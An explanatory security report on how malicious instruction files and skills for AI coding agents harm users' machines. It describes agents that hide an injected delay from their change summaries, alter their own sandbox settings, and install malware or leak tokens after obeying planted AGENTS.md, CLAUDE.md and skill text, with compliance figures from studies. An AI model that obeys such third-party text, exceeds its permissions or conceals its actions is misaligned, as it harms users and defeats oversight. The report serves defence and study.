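# Untrusted instruction files for AI coding agents: the harms they can cause on a user's machine

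## What an agent instruction file is and what running one allows

A coding agent is an AI model inside a program that lets it read and write files, run shell commands (typed commands that control the computer) and keep working until it finishes a task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Developers direct these agents partly by conversation and partly through instruction files, which are plain-text documents, usually formatted in Markdown, that an agent reads as directions. Most of these files record routine details, such as which command runs a project's tests, how the team names its files, or how to install a program.

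Security researchers study these files because an agent acts on what it reads with the user's permissions. A stranger who writes an instruction file and gets someone's agent to load it may be able to steal data from the user's machine or damage the machine without sending a conventional program.

### The agent loop

Every coding agent runs the same short cycle, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's product in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program first assembles a prompt, meaning all the text the model will receive, with the user's request at the end. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the program to do something, such as list the contents of a folder. The program carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user,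 and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model can access the disk only through the program around it, which developers call the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent chooses which commands to run. It might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

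Codex gives each item in the prompt a role, which sets how much weight the item should carry. The roles rank from system at the top through developer and user down to assistant. This matters for security because an item's role does not show who wrote it. Codex gathers the user's standing instructions from several sources and inserts them under the same role as the message the user types. Codex also adds tool results to the prompt, so when the agent opens a project's README file, the README's text becomes part of the next prompt.

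Prompt injection is text from a third party that a model follows as if its user had written it. It can work because the agent's loop has no step that separates the user's instructions from a third party's. Models do not always follow such text, and how often they do varies a good deal with the model and the wording.

### Project files, skills and specifications

Claude Code loads project instruction files automatically. At the start of each session, it reads any file named CLAUDE.md in the folder where the user starts it and in every folder above. It loads CLAUDE.md files in subfolders later, when it reads or edits a file in the same subfolder. If a project has no CLAUDE.md, recent versions read AGENTS.md, the equivalent file that other coding agents use. These files can also import other files, which can import more, up to four in a chain.

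Anthropic recommends sharing project instruction files through version control, the system in which a team stores its code and its history. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore change the agent's directions. Claude Code shows an approval dialog the first time a project file imports something from outside the working folder, which Anthropic describes as protection against files that other people commit. Imports from inside the project do not trigger the dialog. Anthropic also describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as context rather than enforced configuration, so neither a malicious line nor a line forbidding the agent to open private keys is guaranteed to take effect.

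A skill is a folder with an instruction file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts, which an agent loads for a certain kind of task. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have since adopted the format. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* describes how skills load in stages. At startup, the agent receives only each skill's name and description. It reads the full SKILL.md when a task matches the description, and runs the scripts if the instructions call for them. This saves space in the prompt, but because every description stays there, a malicious sentence in one can reach the model even if the user never needs the skill.

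People find skills through registries, public sites that list them for installation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two large registries in January 2026 for *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Both registries mainly index public code repositories, and neither vets what it lists. The researchers ran the suspicious skills in isolated containers, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16% of the total.

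Natural-language specifications are the newest form of instruction file. Instead of downloading code, the user has an agent write the software from a description.

One example is whenwords, a library Drew Breunig released in January 2026 that turns timestamps into phrases like "3 hours ago". As Breunig (2026) explains in *All You Need is Specs?*, it consists of a specification of about 500 lines, a file of 125 test cases, and an installation prompt for the user to paste into an agent. The prompt directs the agent to read the specification, generate tests, write five functions and keep running the tests until all of them pass. Running the tests means executing code that the agent has just written from somebody else's text. Claude passed all the tests at the first attempt in every language Breunig tried.

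Companies have published larger systems the same way. In February 2026, StrongDM, which makes software for managing access permissions, released Attractor, a coding agent designed to work without human interaction. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, found three Markdown files and no code in the repository, along with a note recommending that readers feed the files to a coding agent. The README for *Attractor* gives a one-line prompt to implement Attractor as described at a web address. The product page for *Attractor* lists eighteen community projects based on the specification, in languages from Rust to PHP.

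OpenAI followed in April 2026 with Symphony, a service that watches a team's task board and keeps an agent working on every open task. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Une spécification open source pour l’orchestration de Codex*, describe it as technically just a SPEC.md file. But the README for OpenAI's *Symphony* lets users either have an agent build the service from the specification's web address or run an experimental implementation that OpenAI wrote in Elixir. In frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, the engineer who built the service says that he made a working program first, extracted the specification from it, and then had Codex rebuild the service in several languages to find gaps in the specification. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* reports that OpenAI does not plan to maintain Symphony as a standalone product and treats it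 as something for other teams to study, copy or rebuild. Specifications are easy to copy, and users can easily miss a sentence that someone has altered in a copy.

In January 2026, the documentation company Mintlify proposed install.md, which applies the idea to installation. Many developers already install software by piping a script from a website straight into their shell without reading it. Under the proposal, they would instead pipe English text into an agent, which would work out the right commands for their machine. Mintlify's *The /install.md file* (2026) argues that malicious intent is much harder to hide in plain English than in a complex script. Ryaboy, in *install.md*, adds that users can configure an agent to request approval before each command, but concedes that they should take such files only from sources they trust.

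The argument is somewhat convincing if the user reads the file. It is less convincing given that Mintlify's own template opens with the instruction "Execute all the steps below autonomously", and that an install.md file may direct the agent to run the developer's existing scripts. The readable text can then be a single line that runs an opaque program. Mintlify retired the format on 21 January 2026, eleven days after the date on the proposal, and replaced it with a skill file that covers both installation and use.

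### How the file reached the agent

In the most visible case, the user chose the file by pasting the prompt, piping the address or installing the skill. An agent that follows the file is then doing what the user asked, so prompt injection has a narrower meaning. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, defines it for skills as hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose. Users may choose a file without reading it, and ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* notes that a skill's metadata is just a label, on which anyone can write "official". The Snyk team analysed 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, a registry popular with users of the personal agent OpenClaw, and confirmed that 76 were malicious. That is close to 2%, roughly twelve times the share Liu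 and colleagues found elsewhere. Both figures are minimums, because the Snyk team did not have time to review everything its scanner flagged, and Liu and colleagues ran only the skills that had already matched a suspicious pattern.

A file can also reach the agent without the user noticing. For example, a user copies an unfamiliar repository to investigate a bug and starts an agent inside it, and the agent loads the project file. Claude Code prints a line naming any AGENTS.md it loads at the start of an interactive session, so an attentive user can notice it. Text from outside the project can also reach the agent unnoticed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetch untrusted third-party content such as web pages or forum posts. Many of those skills are not malicious, but an attacker who can post on a forum that a skill reads can get text to the agent without access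 to the skill itself.

Reading an instruction file carefully before running it does not protect a user if the file changes later. For example, the skill for Moltbook, a site that AI agents visit on their users' behalf, had agents check the site periodically and download their instructions again whenever a new version appeared. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the site's operator could have taken over the agents of 1.5 million users by publishing a malicious update, though they do not allege that it did. SafeDep describes a slower attack, in which a skill includes a harmless script that depends on an outside package without fixing the package's version. The attacker waits until people trust the skill, then publishes a malicious version of the package, which the script downloads on its next run. The prompts for Attractor and Symphony have a similar weakness, since each points to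 a web address whose owner can change the contents at any time.

A malicious skill can also change instruction files on the user's own disk. If it writes a few lines into CLAUDE.md, a file the user regards as their own, the agent loads those directions in later sessions.

### What the user's account can reach

A program normally inherits the permissions of the user account that started it. Anthropic describes the consequence for Claude Code: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

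A developer's account can usually read the source code of every project in the home folder, the private keys that log in to servers, the access tokens for cloud services and package registries, and any documents and browser data stored there. It can open network connections, use the processor and graphics card, install software within the home folder, and set a program to restart at the next login. It can delete or overwrite anything it owns, including backups on an attached drive. If a developer has a token that allows updates to a company's live database, the agent can use it to make updates too. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before editing them so that users can undo the edits, but Anthropic warns that the snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems.

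A process normally needs administrator rights to replace parts of the operating system, install drivers or system-wide services, read other people's accounts, or stop security software that protects the whole machine. For example, Anthropic has companies place centrally managed instructions in system locations, such as Program Files on Windows, which an ordinary account can read but normally cannot change.

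Developers can gain administrator rights more easily than most office workers can. Many are administrators of their own laptops, so an agent can propose a command that needs elevated rights and the user can approve it by typing a password. Some common development tools, including container software, can give users nearly the same powers as an administrator without a password. But an attacker who wants keys, code or computing time has little reason to seek higher rights, because the user's account already has access to all of these.

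### Auto-approval and sandboxes

An agent can ask the user for permission before each consequential step. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Auto-approval lets the agent run commands without asking the user, to varying degrees. One Claude Code mode accepts file edits and a few common file operations within the project and asks about the rest, while another skips nearly all prompts.

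In a third mode, auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews most actions in place of the person and blocks those it rates as risky. By default it blocks downloading code and immediately running it, and it aims to stop actions that appear to result from hostile content. Anthropic cautions that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

Auto mode used to be optional. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced it as the starting mode for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026, and later versions of Claude Code extended this to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Under the default settings, then, no human reads most commands before they run. Skill authors can also pre-approve certain tools through a field in the skill format, which SafeDep lists as a threat.

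A sandbox is an enforced limit on which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. It restricts what an action can affect once the approval step has allowed it to go ahead. A command that runs unseen inside a strict sandbox may do less damage than one that a tired user approves outside it.

A sandbox's coverage needs to be checked in each product. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, must enforce their own limits. For Symphony, OpenAI prescribes no single approval or sandbox policy. It leaves that decision to whoever builds the service and warns that the preview is for trusted environments.

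### The attacker's position and aims

The attacker considered here controls only the text of an instruction file and anything the file links to, such as a bundled script, a package or a web page. The attacker has no password or existing access to the machine, has not tampered with the model or the agent program, and cannot type into the user's conversation. Liu and colleagues assume a similar attacker, a publisher who distributes skills to unsuspecting users, and they also exclude attacks on the underlying model.

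Within those limits, the payload, the part of an attack that does the harm, can be code or a sentence the agent acts on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call such sentences natural language malware and note that writing them takes no deep technical knowledge. Their sample suggests that attackers prefer not to rely on them alone. Every confirmed malicious skill contained malicious code patterns, and 91% also used prompt injection, often to prepare the agent to accept code that a person would reject.

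The evidence suggests that attackers tend to run organised, repeated campaigns rather than lone experiments. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of the malicious skills they identified to a single actor who used a template to imitate known brands, and the Snyk team found one party behind more than 40 near-identical skills. Money is the obvious motive for work on that scale. Other plausible attackers include spies seeking source code, saboteurs with a grudge, and thieves who have taken over a respected project's account. Some motives remain unclear. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw skills that prompt agents to disable security measures with no immediate benefit to the skill's author, and judged the intent mostly destructive.

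Four harms follow from what such attackers could want and what the user's account can reach.

| Harm | What the victim stands to lose | Likely motive | Rights the attack normally needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of credentials, code and files | Keys, tokens, source code, private documents | Resale, extortion, espionage, entry to other systems | The user's own |
| Cryptomining and other theft of computing resources | Processor and graphics time, electricity, cloud budget | Money | The user's own |
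| Disabling protections | Security software, the agent's approval rules and sandbox | Clearing the way for another harm | Administrator rights for machine-wide software; often the user's own for the agent's settings |
| Deletion, encryption and other destruction | Files, backups, remote databases | Extortion, sabotage | The user's own, for anything the user can change |

Theft involves exfiltration, which is sending data from a machine to someone not entitled to it. Any of the four can also result from malware delivery, in which the agent downloads and starts a program that carries out the harm. The three main attack techniques the Snyk team identified were malware downloads, data theft and the disabling of security measures. Neither that team nor Liu and colleagues had a separate category for cryptomining, so a skill that fetched a mining program would appear in their figures as a suspicious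 download or as remote code execution.

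## How a sentence in a file becomes a command on the machine

An instruction file can harm a machine only after six steps, and an attack can fail at any of them. The file arrives, the agent's program loads it, the model interprets it, the model proposes a command, the program checks the command against its permission rules, and the command runs.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an October 2026 case in which a coding agent followed an instruction in an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder and tried to install a known malicious package. The company, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, stopped the agent from installing it.

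### One file, from arrival to execution

Nobody knows how the file reached the folder. Forever Security built a web page that can save a file to a visitor's Downloads folder without a click, so a website could have planted it, but the company has no evidence that one did. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the news site BleepingComputer tried the page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they displayed a download notification, while Brave asked the user first. A browser that asks first or a user who notices the download can therefore stop the attack when the file arrives. The operating system is less help, because the approval it requires before running a downloaded program doesn't apply to a text file.

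The file has no effect until an agent loads it. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, explains that Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, but that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. People start agents in Downloads to tidy the folder or to work on a file they have just saved. Starting the agent in a different folder would have stopped this attack. Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md files since September 2026, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), so one planted file can reach users of both products.

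The number of people this exposes is hard to estimate. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but its customers are companies, and a company may count if only one employee does this. The post's opening summary for managers instead gives the figure as the share of companies with any employees using such agents.

Once the program has loaded the file, the model interprets it alongside the user's request. The planted file was 13 KB long and looked like routine engineering guidelines, with the attack in a section near the end. Markovic reports that the length and dull tone helped, because the model refuses a short request to install the package. The attack fails at this stage if the model rejects the instruction as dangerous or irrelevant to the task, or if it happens to overlook the instruction.

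If the model follows the instruction, it proposes a command as a tool call. An attacker can supply the exact command, as this one did, or describe a goal and let the model work out how to reach it. Describing a goal suits an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's machine, but the model may then write a command that doesn't work. Proposing a command gives the model another chance to detect a problem, for example by opening a script before running it.

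The permission check comes next, and it can block the command or refer it to a person for approval. But that person may not realise that the command came from a stranger's file. In this case the package was called function-color, which would look ordinary in a JavaScript project. Codex also followed the planted file's instructions to change its own settings first, so that the installation would run outside its usual limits.

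At the last step, a sandbox can cut off the network or the files that the command needs, and security software can block the command. Forever Security's product blocked the installation before any code ran. The command can also fail because the attacker's resources are no longer available. npm, the public registry for JavaScript code that hosted the package, has since removed it.

It is unclear what a completed installation would have done to this customer. David notes that the package belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows, yet the planted file relied on a tool that exists only on macOS. The attacker may have combined incompatible parts.

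Forever Security then tried the attacker's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine and reported that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. In most of these tests, the researchers replaced the package with a harmless stand-in that opens a calculator, and they ran the real package once.

Claude Code was much harder to manipulate. The researchers had to write their own CLAUDE.md file and use a different attack, in which the agent changes a setting so that its requests, along with the user's login token, go to the attacker's server. Claude Code did this about 50% of the time.

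These figures all come from a company that sells a product to defend against the attack, and KIberblick points out that the post doubles as advertising. The discovery concerns one file on one machine. Forever Security also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. That seems too strong, since Codex already decides which folders to trust and OpenAI could exclude Downloads.

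### Commands that run before the model reads anything

A model can refuse a dangerous instruction only if it reads the instruction before the command runs. In some products, commands supplied by a project or skill have run before the model read them.

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) examines a Claude Code feature that lets a skill include commands whose output becomes part of the prompt. For example, a skill that summarises a proposed code change can use the feature to fetch the latest version. Claude Code runs these commands first and sends the model only the results.

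The researchers demonstrated the risk with Clawsights, a real skill that offers Claude Code users a leaderboard of their activity. The skill collects the user's GitHub login token and uploads it with a usage report. The researchers redirected the upload to their own address and ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, which identified the theft and refused to continue.

They then moved the same commands into the part of the skill that runs in advance. This time the token left the machine before the model received anything. The model still output a message saying it would not execute the skill, so a user who read it would have believed that nothing had happened. Companies can turn off this advance execution for skills that come from users, projects and plugins.

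Project settings, like skills, can run commands early. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes projects that run code as soon as the user marks the project's folder as trusted, before the user types a request. In Codex, a project's settings could start a local program. In Claude Code, they could make the agent's routine startup checks run a program stored in the project. Neither attack needed a response from the model or approval for a shell command.

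OpenAI had already added a separate review for hooks, which are commands that run at set points in a session. The researchers looked for and found a route that this review did not cover.

Attackers already use similar methods. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. The code editor Visual Studio Code then ran tasks from those projects. In another case, three malicious npm packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

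In all these cases, the user's decision to trust the folder or install the package matters far more than the model's judgement. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented these attacks. They also depend on settings and executable code that come with a project, so they resemble ordinary malware more than the Downloads case does.

### Instruction files written by a dependency

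An attack can also start with code that writes an instruction file. Most software depends on packages that other people maintain, and those packages can write files when they run. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious package wrote an AGENTS.md file for Codex to find.

NVIDIA's security testers built a small program in the language Go that printed "Hello, World!" and depended on a package they had made. The package did nothing unusual unless it detected that it was running inside Codex's environment. There, it wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions that were presented as overriding the user's requests. The agent was to add a five-minute delay to the start of every Go program, ignore what the user had asked for, and leave the delay out of its reports.

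A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". Codex left the old greeting in place and added the delay, along with a comment with a request that AI summarisers not mention it. The summary of the proposed change omitted the delay, so a developer who read only the summary would have had no reason to look for it. Both the delay and the comment were visible in the changed code.

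NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly add to the risk from a compromised package, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since an attacker whose package is already running can do harm directly.

OpenAI is right about the machine where the package runs, but the attacker gains influence over the code that the developer goes on to share. A five-minute delay is only a nuisance, but the same method could insert something worse into a project, and colleagues who accept the change would then run it on other machines. NVIDIA suggests that attackers might use the method to run code in the automated checks that many teams apply to proposed changes.

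A dependency can therefore also change an instruction file after the user has read it. NVIDIA recommends pinning packages to exact versions, restricting which programs can write to instruction files, and setting alerts for unexpected changes to those files.

### How often agents accept a malicious skill

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the middle step, where a model reads an instruction and either acts on it or does not. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose engineers had access to both of the agents in the study, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

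The researchers took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of tests based on real attackers' behaviour. Six language models each wrote a short, harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 malicious skills. Each skill presented its command as a mandatory check to run before any coding. The researchers then mixed the malicious skills with legitimate ones.

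In each run, an agent received a project containing one malicious skill and a request to build a simple web app. The two agents were Gemini CLI, using Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen Code, using Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Both had auto-approval switched on, and each run was limited to 120 seconds. The study covers 5,629 completed runs.

Gemini CLI complied in 95.5–96.1% of its runs and Qwen Code in 71.6–74.0%. The lower figures come from a majority vote by three small language models that read the transcripts. The higher figures also count runs in which the agent had clearly committed to running the command but the majority vote was that it had not complied.

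The three judges disagreed about Qwen Code's compliance rate, with one putting it at 22.4% and another at 94.8%. Many transcripts were ambiguous because the agent mentioned the command and then moved on to the web app without committing to it. To check the judges' vote, one researcher labelled 240 transcripts by hand without seeing their answers. These labels gave estimated rates of 70.9% for Qwen Code, with a margin of about five points either way, and 95.5% for Gemini CLI. The overall rates therefore seem to be sound measures of what the agents wrote.

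The model used to write the command's description made little difference. Gemini CLI's rate varied by only 1.3 points across the six models, and Qwen Code's ranged from 67.7% to 76.9%. Descriptions from Llama-3-8B, an old model small enough to run on a good home computer, worked about as well as those from the commercial models, so an attacker doesn't need an advanced model to write a persuasive skill.

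The agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 112 runs (1.99%). In one of these, Qwen Code opened the script it was supposed to run, saw that it would delete the entire file system, and built the web app without running it.

Attacks also rarely failed because the agent recognized them. In half of the 843 runs where the agents did not comply, they never mentioned the command, and in another 28% they mentioned it but neither agreed nor refused to run it. Qwen Code rejected the command as irrelevant to the web app in 74 runs, which Gemini CLI never did. A user would have been safe in all of these runs, but a slightly different request might have led the agent to notice the command or consider it relevant.

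### Compliance by type of attack

Yang and colleagues sorted the commands by tactic, the attacker's aim as classified in ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE. The percentages below are the higher of the two estimates.

| ATT&CK tactic | Attacker's aim | Runs | Both agents | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial access | Get into a system | 250 | 91.2% | 95.2% | 87.2% |
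| Defense evasion | Avoid detection | 1,426 | 90.4% | 96.1% | 84.7% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher permissions | 932 | 86.6% | 95.5% | 77.7% |
| Discovery | Explore the system | 956 | 86.5% | 97.1% | 75.9% |
| Credential access | Steal account names and passwords | 623 | 83.6% | 97.1% | 70.1% |
| Execution | Run malicious code | 536 | 83.2% | 97.8% | 68.7% |
| Collection | Gather useful data | 191 | 79.1% | 97.9% | 60.4% |
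| Persistence | Keep access over time | 96 | 77.1% | 93.8% | 60.4% |
| Command and control | Communicate with compromised systems | 228 | 73.2% | 97.4% | 49.1% |
| Impact | Disrupt or destroy data | 260 | 72.3% | 87.9% | 56.2% |
| Exfiltration | Send data out | 131 | 67.2% | 95.5% | 38.5% |

Gemini CLI complied at a similar rate whatever the command was for, with a low of 87.9% for commands that disrupt or destroy data. Qwen Code's rate varied more by purpose. It complied with most commands for avoiding detection but with fewer than 40% of those for sending data out.

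Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen Code treated network connections and destructive commands as outside the scope of a local coding task, while commands that clear logs or inspect the system resemble ordinary setup. This explanation fits the 74 runs in which Qwen Code called the command irrelevant. If it is correct, the protection probably depends on the task. If a user asked for help uploading files to a server, Qwen Code might no longer treat a command that sends data off the machine as irrelevant.

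The figures for the smaller categories are less certain than they look. The study tested each command in six skills on two agents, so the 131 exfiltration runs cover only about eleven different commands. A few unusually obvious commands could account for much of the difference. The study's published range for exfiltration, 58.7–74.6% for both agents combined, treats the runs as independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

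### Declared intent and execution

The study's main weakness is its definition of a successful attack, which includes cases where the agent only declared an intent to run the command as well as cases where it ran it. For example, Gemini CLI's statement "I will run the preflight command as mandated by the project guidelines" counted as a success.

The researchers also looked for evidence in shell logs and transcripts that the commands had run, and confirmed execution in one of 5,629 runs. They attribute the low count to the time limit, which tended to cut the agent off after it had declared its intent, and to the sandbox, which restricted what it could write. They observed no evidence of execution in the other runs, but this does not prove that nothing ran.

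This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues defend the 120-second limit by saying that it gave both agents enough time in early trials to read the skill and either invoke or decline the command. If that was generally true, more than one run might have left a trace. A longer test on a disposable machine with fewer restrictions would settle the question.

Some of the commands would also have failed on a typical developer's account. One of the published examples for initial access changes the password of a built-in system account, which normally requires administrator rights. If an agent agrees to run such a command, the study counts it as a success, just as it does when an agent agrees to read a file that the user owns.

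Other choices in the study may have raised or lowered the rates. The request to build a web app also told the agents to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without interaction, which encouraged them to follow a step labelled as mandatory. But the researchers used only one kind of disguise, and they argue that more elaborate ones could work better. They therefore treat their rates as a lower bound on the risk from skills. This is reasonable for how often an agent can be persuaded, but not for how often a machine is harmed, because the study hardly tested the last two steps.

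### Resistance in newer models

Newer models have replaced both models that Yang and colleagues tested, and Anthropic's published results suggest that models can do much better. Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the tests the company ran before releasing the model in June 2026. In coding tasks, prompt injection attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker adjusted the text in response to the model's behaviour, with 200 attempts in each scenario.

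Other results from 2026 are mostly consistent with this. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 did. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. However, Mythos 5's coding safety scores fell between those of two earlier Claude models.

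Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, finds that the model matched or improved on Opus 5 in every prompt injection test it reports. But in agent tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. This matters for instruction files because a user who installs a skill or pastes a prompt has in effect made the requests it contains. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

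A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An attacker who publishes a skill gets a new attempt each time someone uses it, though the attempts are on different people's machines and the attacker may not learn why earlier ones failed.

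The results for Claude also can't be compared directly with those of Yang and colleagues, because the attacks, tasks and definitions of success differ. Such differences may help explain why Forever Security achieved a success rate of roughly 50% against Claude Code, far above 0.41%. It put its instructions in a CLAUDE.md and disguised the harmful change as a company's network setting. A model can be good at ignoring hostile text on a web page and still follow a plausible instruction in a file that it has good reason to treat as the user's own.

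Newer models don't always do better on a particular attack either. After Opus 4.6 refused to run the Clawsights skill, Datadog Security Labs tested the same skill on Opus 4.7, its successor, with the commands back in the text that the model reads. Opus 4.7 consistently ran the skill without identifying the theft.

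## How these attacks differ from ordinary malware

Among conventional malware, a malicious skill most closely resembles a malicious package, which is code that an attacker publishes on a public registry such as npm or PyPI, hoping developers will install it. Both arrive through a public site and run with the victim's permissions. Most of the differences arise because a skill's effect depends on how a model responds to its instructions.

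| | Malicious package | Malicious instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the harm | Code | Code, prose, or the two together |
| What triggers it | Installing the package or loading it in a program | Usually a user's request that matches the file's subject |
| Whose authority it uses | The user's account | The user's account, the agent's logged-in services and the user's trust in the agent |
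| Same behaviour each time | Mostly | For prose, it varies with the model, the request and chance |
| Adaptation to the machine | Only as far as the attacker programmed it | The agent can fill in details the attacker didn't know |
| Traces | Files, processes and network connections | The same if code runs; otherwise a text file and the agent's own activity |
| Operating-system checks | Checks on compiled programs, few on scripts | None on the text; the usual checks on any program the agent installs |

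### Trigger and authority

Attackers can move ordinary malicious code into a skill almost unchanged. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares a PyPI package with a skill called math-calculator. Both contain nearly the same few lines of code, which connect to the attacker's server and let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The package runs this code during installation, while the skill runs it when an agent uses its calculator script.

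The trigger can also be much narrower. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a presentation skill that does harm only when the user edits an existing PowerPoint file, not when they create a new one. Its editing instructions end with a mandatory "backup" script, which uploads the file to an outside server. The server's address includes the name of SkillJect, an academic project that automates such attacks, so this skill may have been a researcher's test.

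Other skills run their hidden code sooner than a user would expect. One example is better-polymarket, a working tool for looking up betting odds. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus products at once, examines it in *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026). The tool's malicious code ran as soon as the agent loaded the script, even if the agent only needed the help text.

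Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, argues that a skill gains the agent's authority as well as the user's permissions, because it can act through services where the agent is already logged in. If the agent is connected to an email account, a malicious skill can have it send messages without first finding a password. A malicious package on the same machine could often steal the login token and do the same, so the skill mainly saves the attacker some work.

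A malicious instruction file can exploit the user's trust in the agent, which is harder for an ordinary malicious package to do. The security company Trend Micro describes attacks in which the agent passes on a fake setup requirement, and the user complies because the request appears to come from their own assistant.

### ClawHavoc and the fake prerequisite

The best-documented campaign of this kind is ClawHavoc, which appeared on the ClawHub skill registry in early 2026. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and gave the campaign its name. Koi's report, *ClawHavoc* (2026), attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills found in the audit to the campaign.

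The attackers disguised their skills as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers, finance tools and software updaters. Some had names that slightly misspelled ClawHub's own. Each had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section, which claimed the skill needed a utility called openclaw-agent. The section linked Windows users to a program and Mac users to a page with a command to paste into the Terminal.

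The utility was malware. The Windows version could record keystrokes, and the Mac command fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Atomic Stealer's makers rent it to other criminals for $500–1,000 a month.

None of this malware was new, and the way it spread was familiar too. Trend Micro had documented Atomic Stealer in pirated Mac software in September 2025. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, compares the method to ClickFix, a scam in which a web page persuades people to run a harmful command themselves.

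An agent might now carry out malicious instructions on the user's behalf. Trend Micro studied 39 closely related skills that sent the agent to a website for a fake command-line tool. When OpenClaw used Claude Opus 4.5, it detected the trick and stopped. When it used GPT-4o, it either installed the tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. The same file can therefore be harmless or dangerous depending on the model, but both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how many users are at risk today.

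The malware still had to get past the Mac's own defences. macOS rejected the program because it had no signature from a registered developer. If the user went ahead anyway, the malware showed a fake dialog box asking for their password, and another prompt requested control of Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users might already have granted control of Finder. The agent helped the attacker mostly at the beginning, and after that the attack faced many of the same obstacles as malware from a pirated app.

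Those obstacles do not always stop an attack. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a later campaign that AIR Security discovered. Since July 2026, an attacker has published copies of popular coding-agent skills. These copies start a genuine program that has a valid signature and then loads the attacker's code, so checking the signature would not reveal the problem. Windows malware used this method long before skills existed.

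### Variation, adaptation and traces

Analysts can often learn what a malicious package does by running it in a laboratory. NVIDIA's test package is an exception because it activated only inside Codex, but it still followed a fixed rule that an analyst could find in its code.

Malicious instructions written in prose are less predictable than ordinary malware. Janus and Simpson (2026) explain in *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* that much of an agent's logic is inferred from its prompts, context and tools rather than written into its code. An analyst who tests a malicious instruction once and sees nothing happen therefore can't conclude that it is safe. An instruction that worked in the attacker's own tests may also fail on a victim's machine.

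An attacker using an instruction file can name a goal and leave the details to the agent, whereas a program that steals cloud keys needs a list of places to look. The ClawHavoc attackers instead wrote separate directions for Windows and macOS and delivered a conventional program on each, presumably because a program they had already tested was more dependable.

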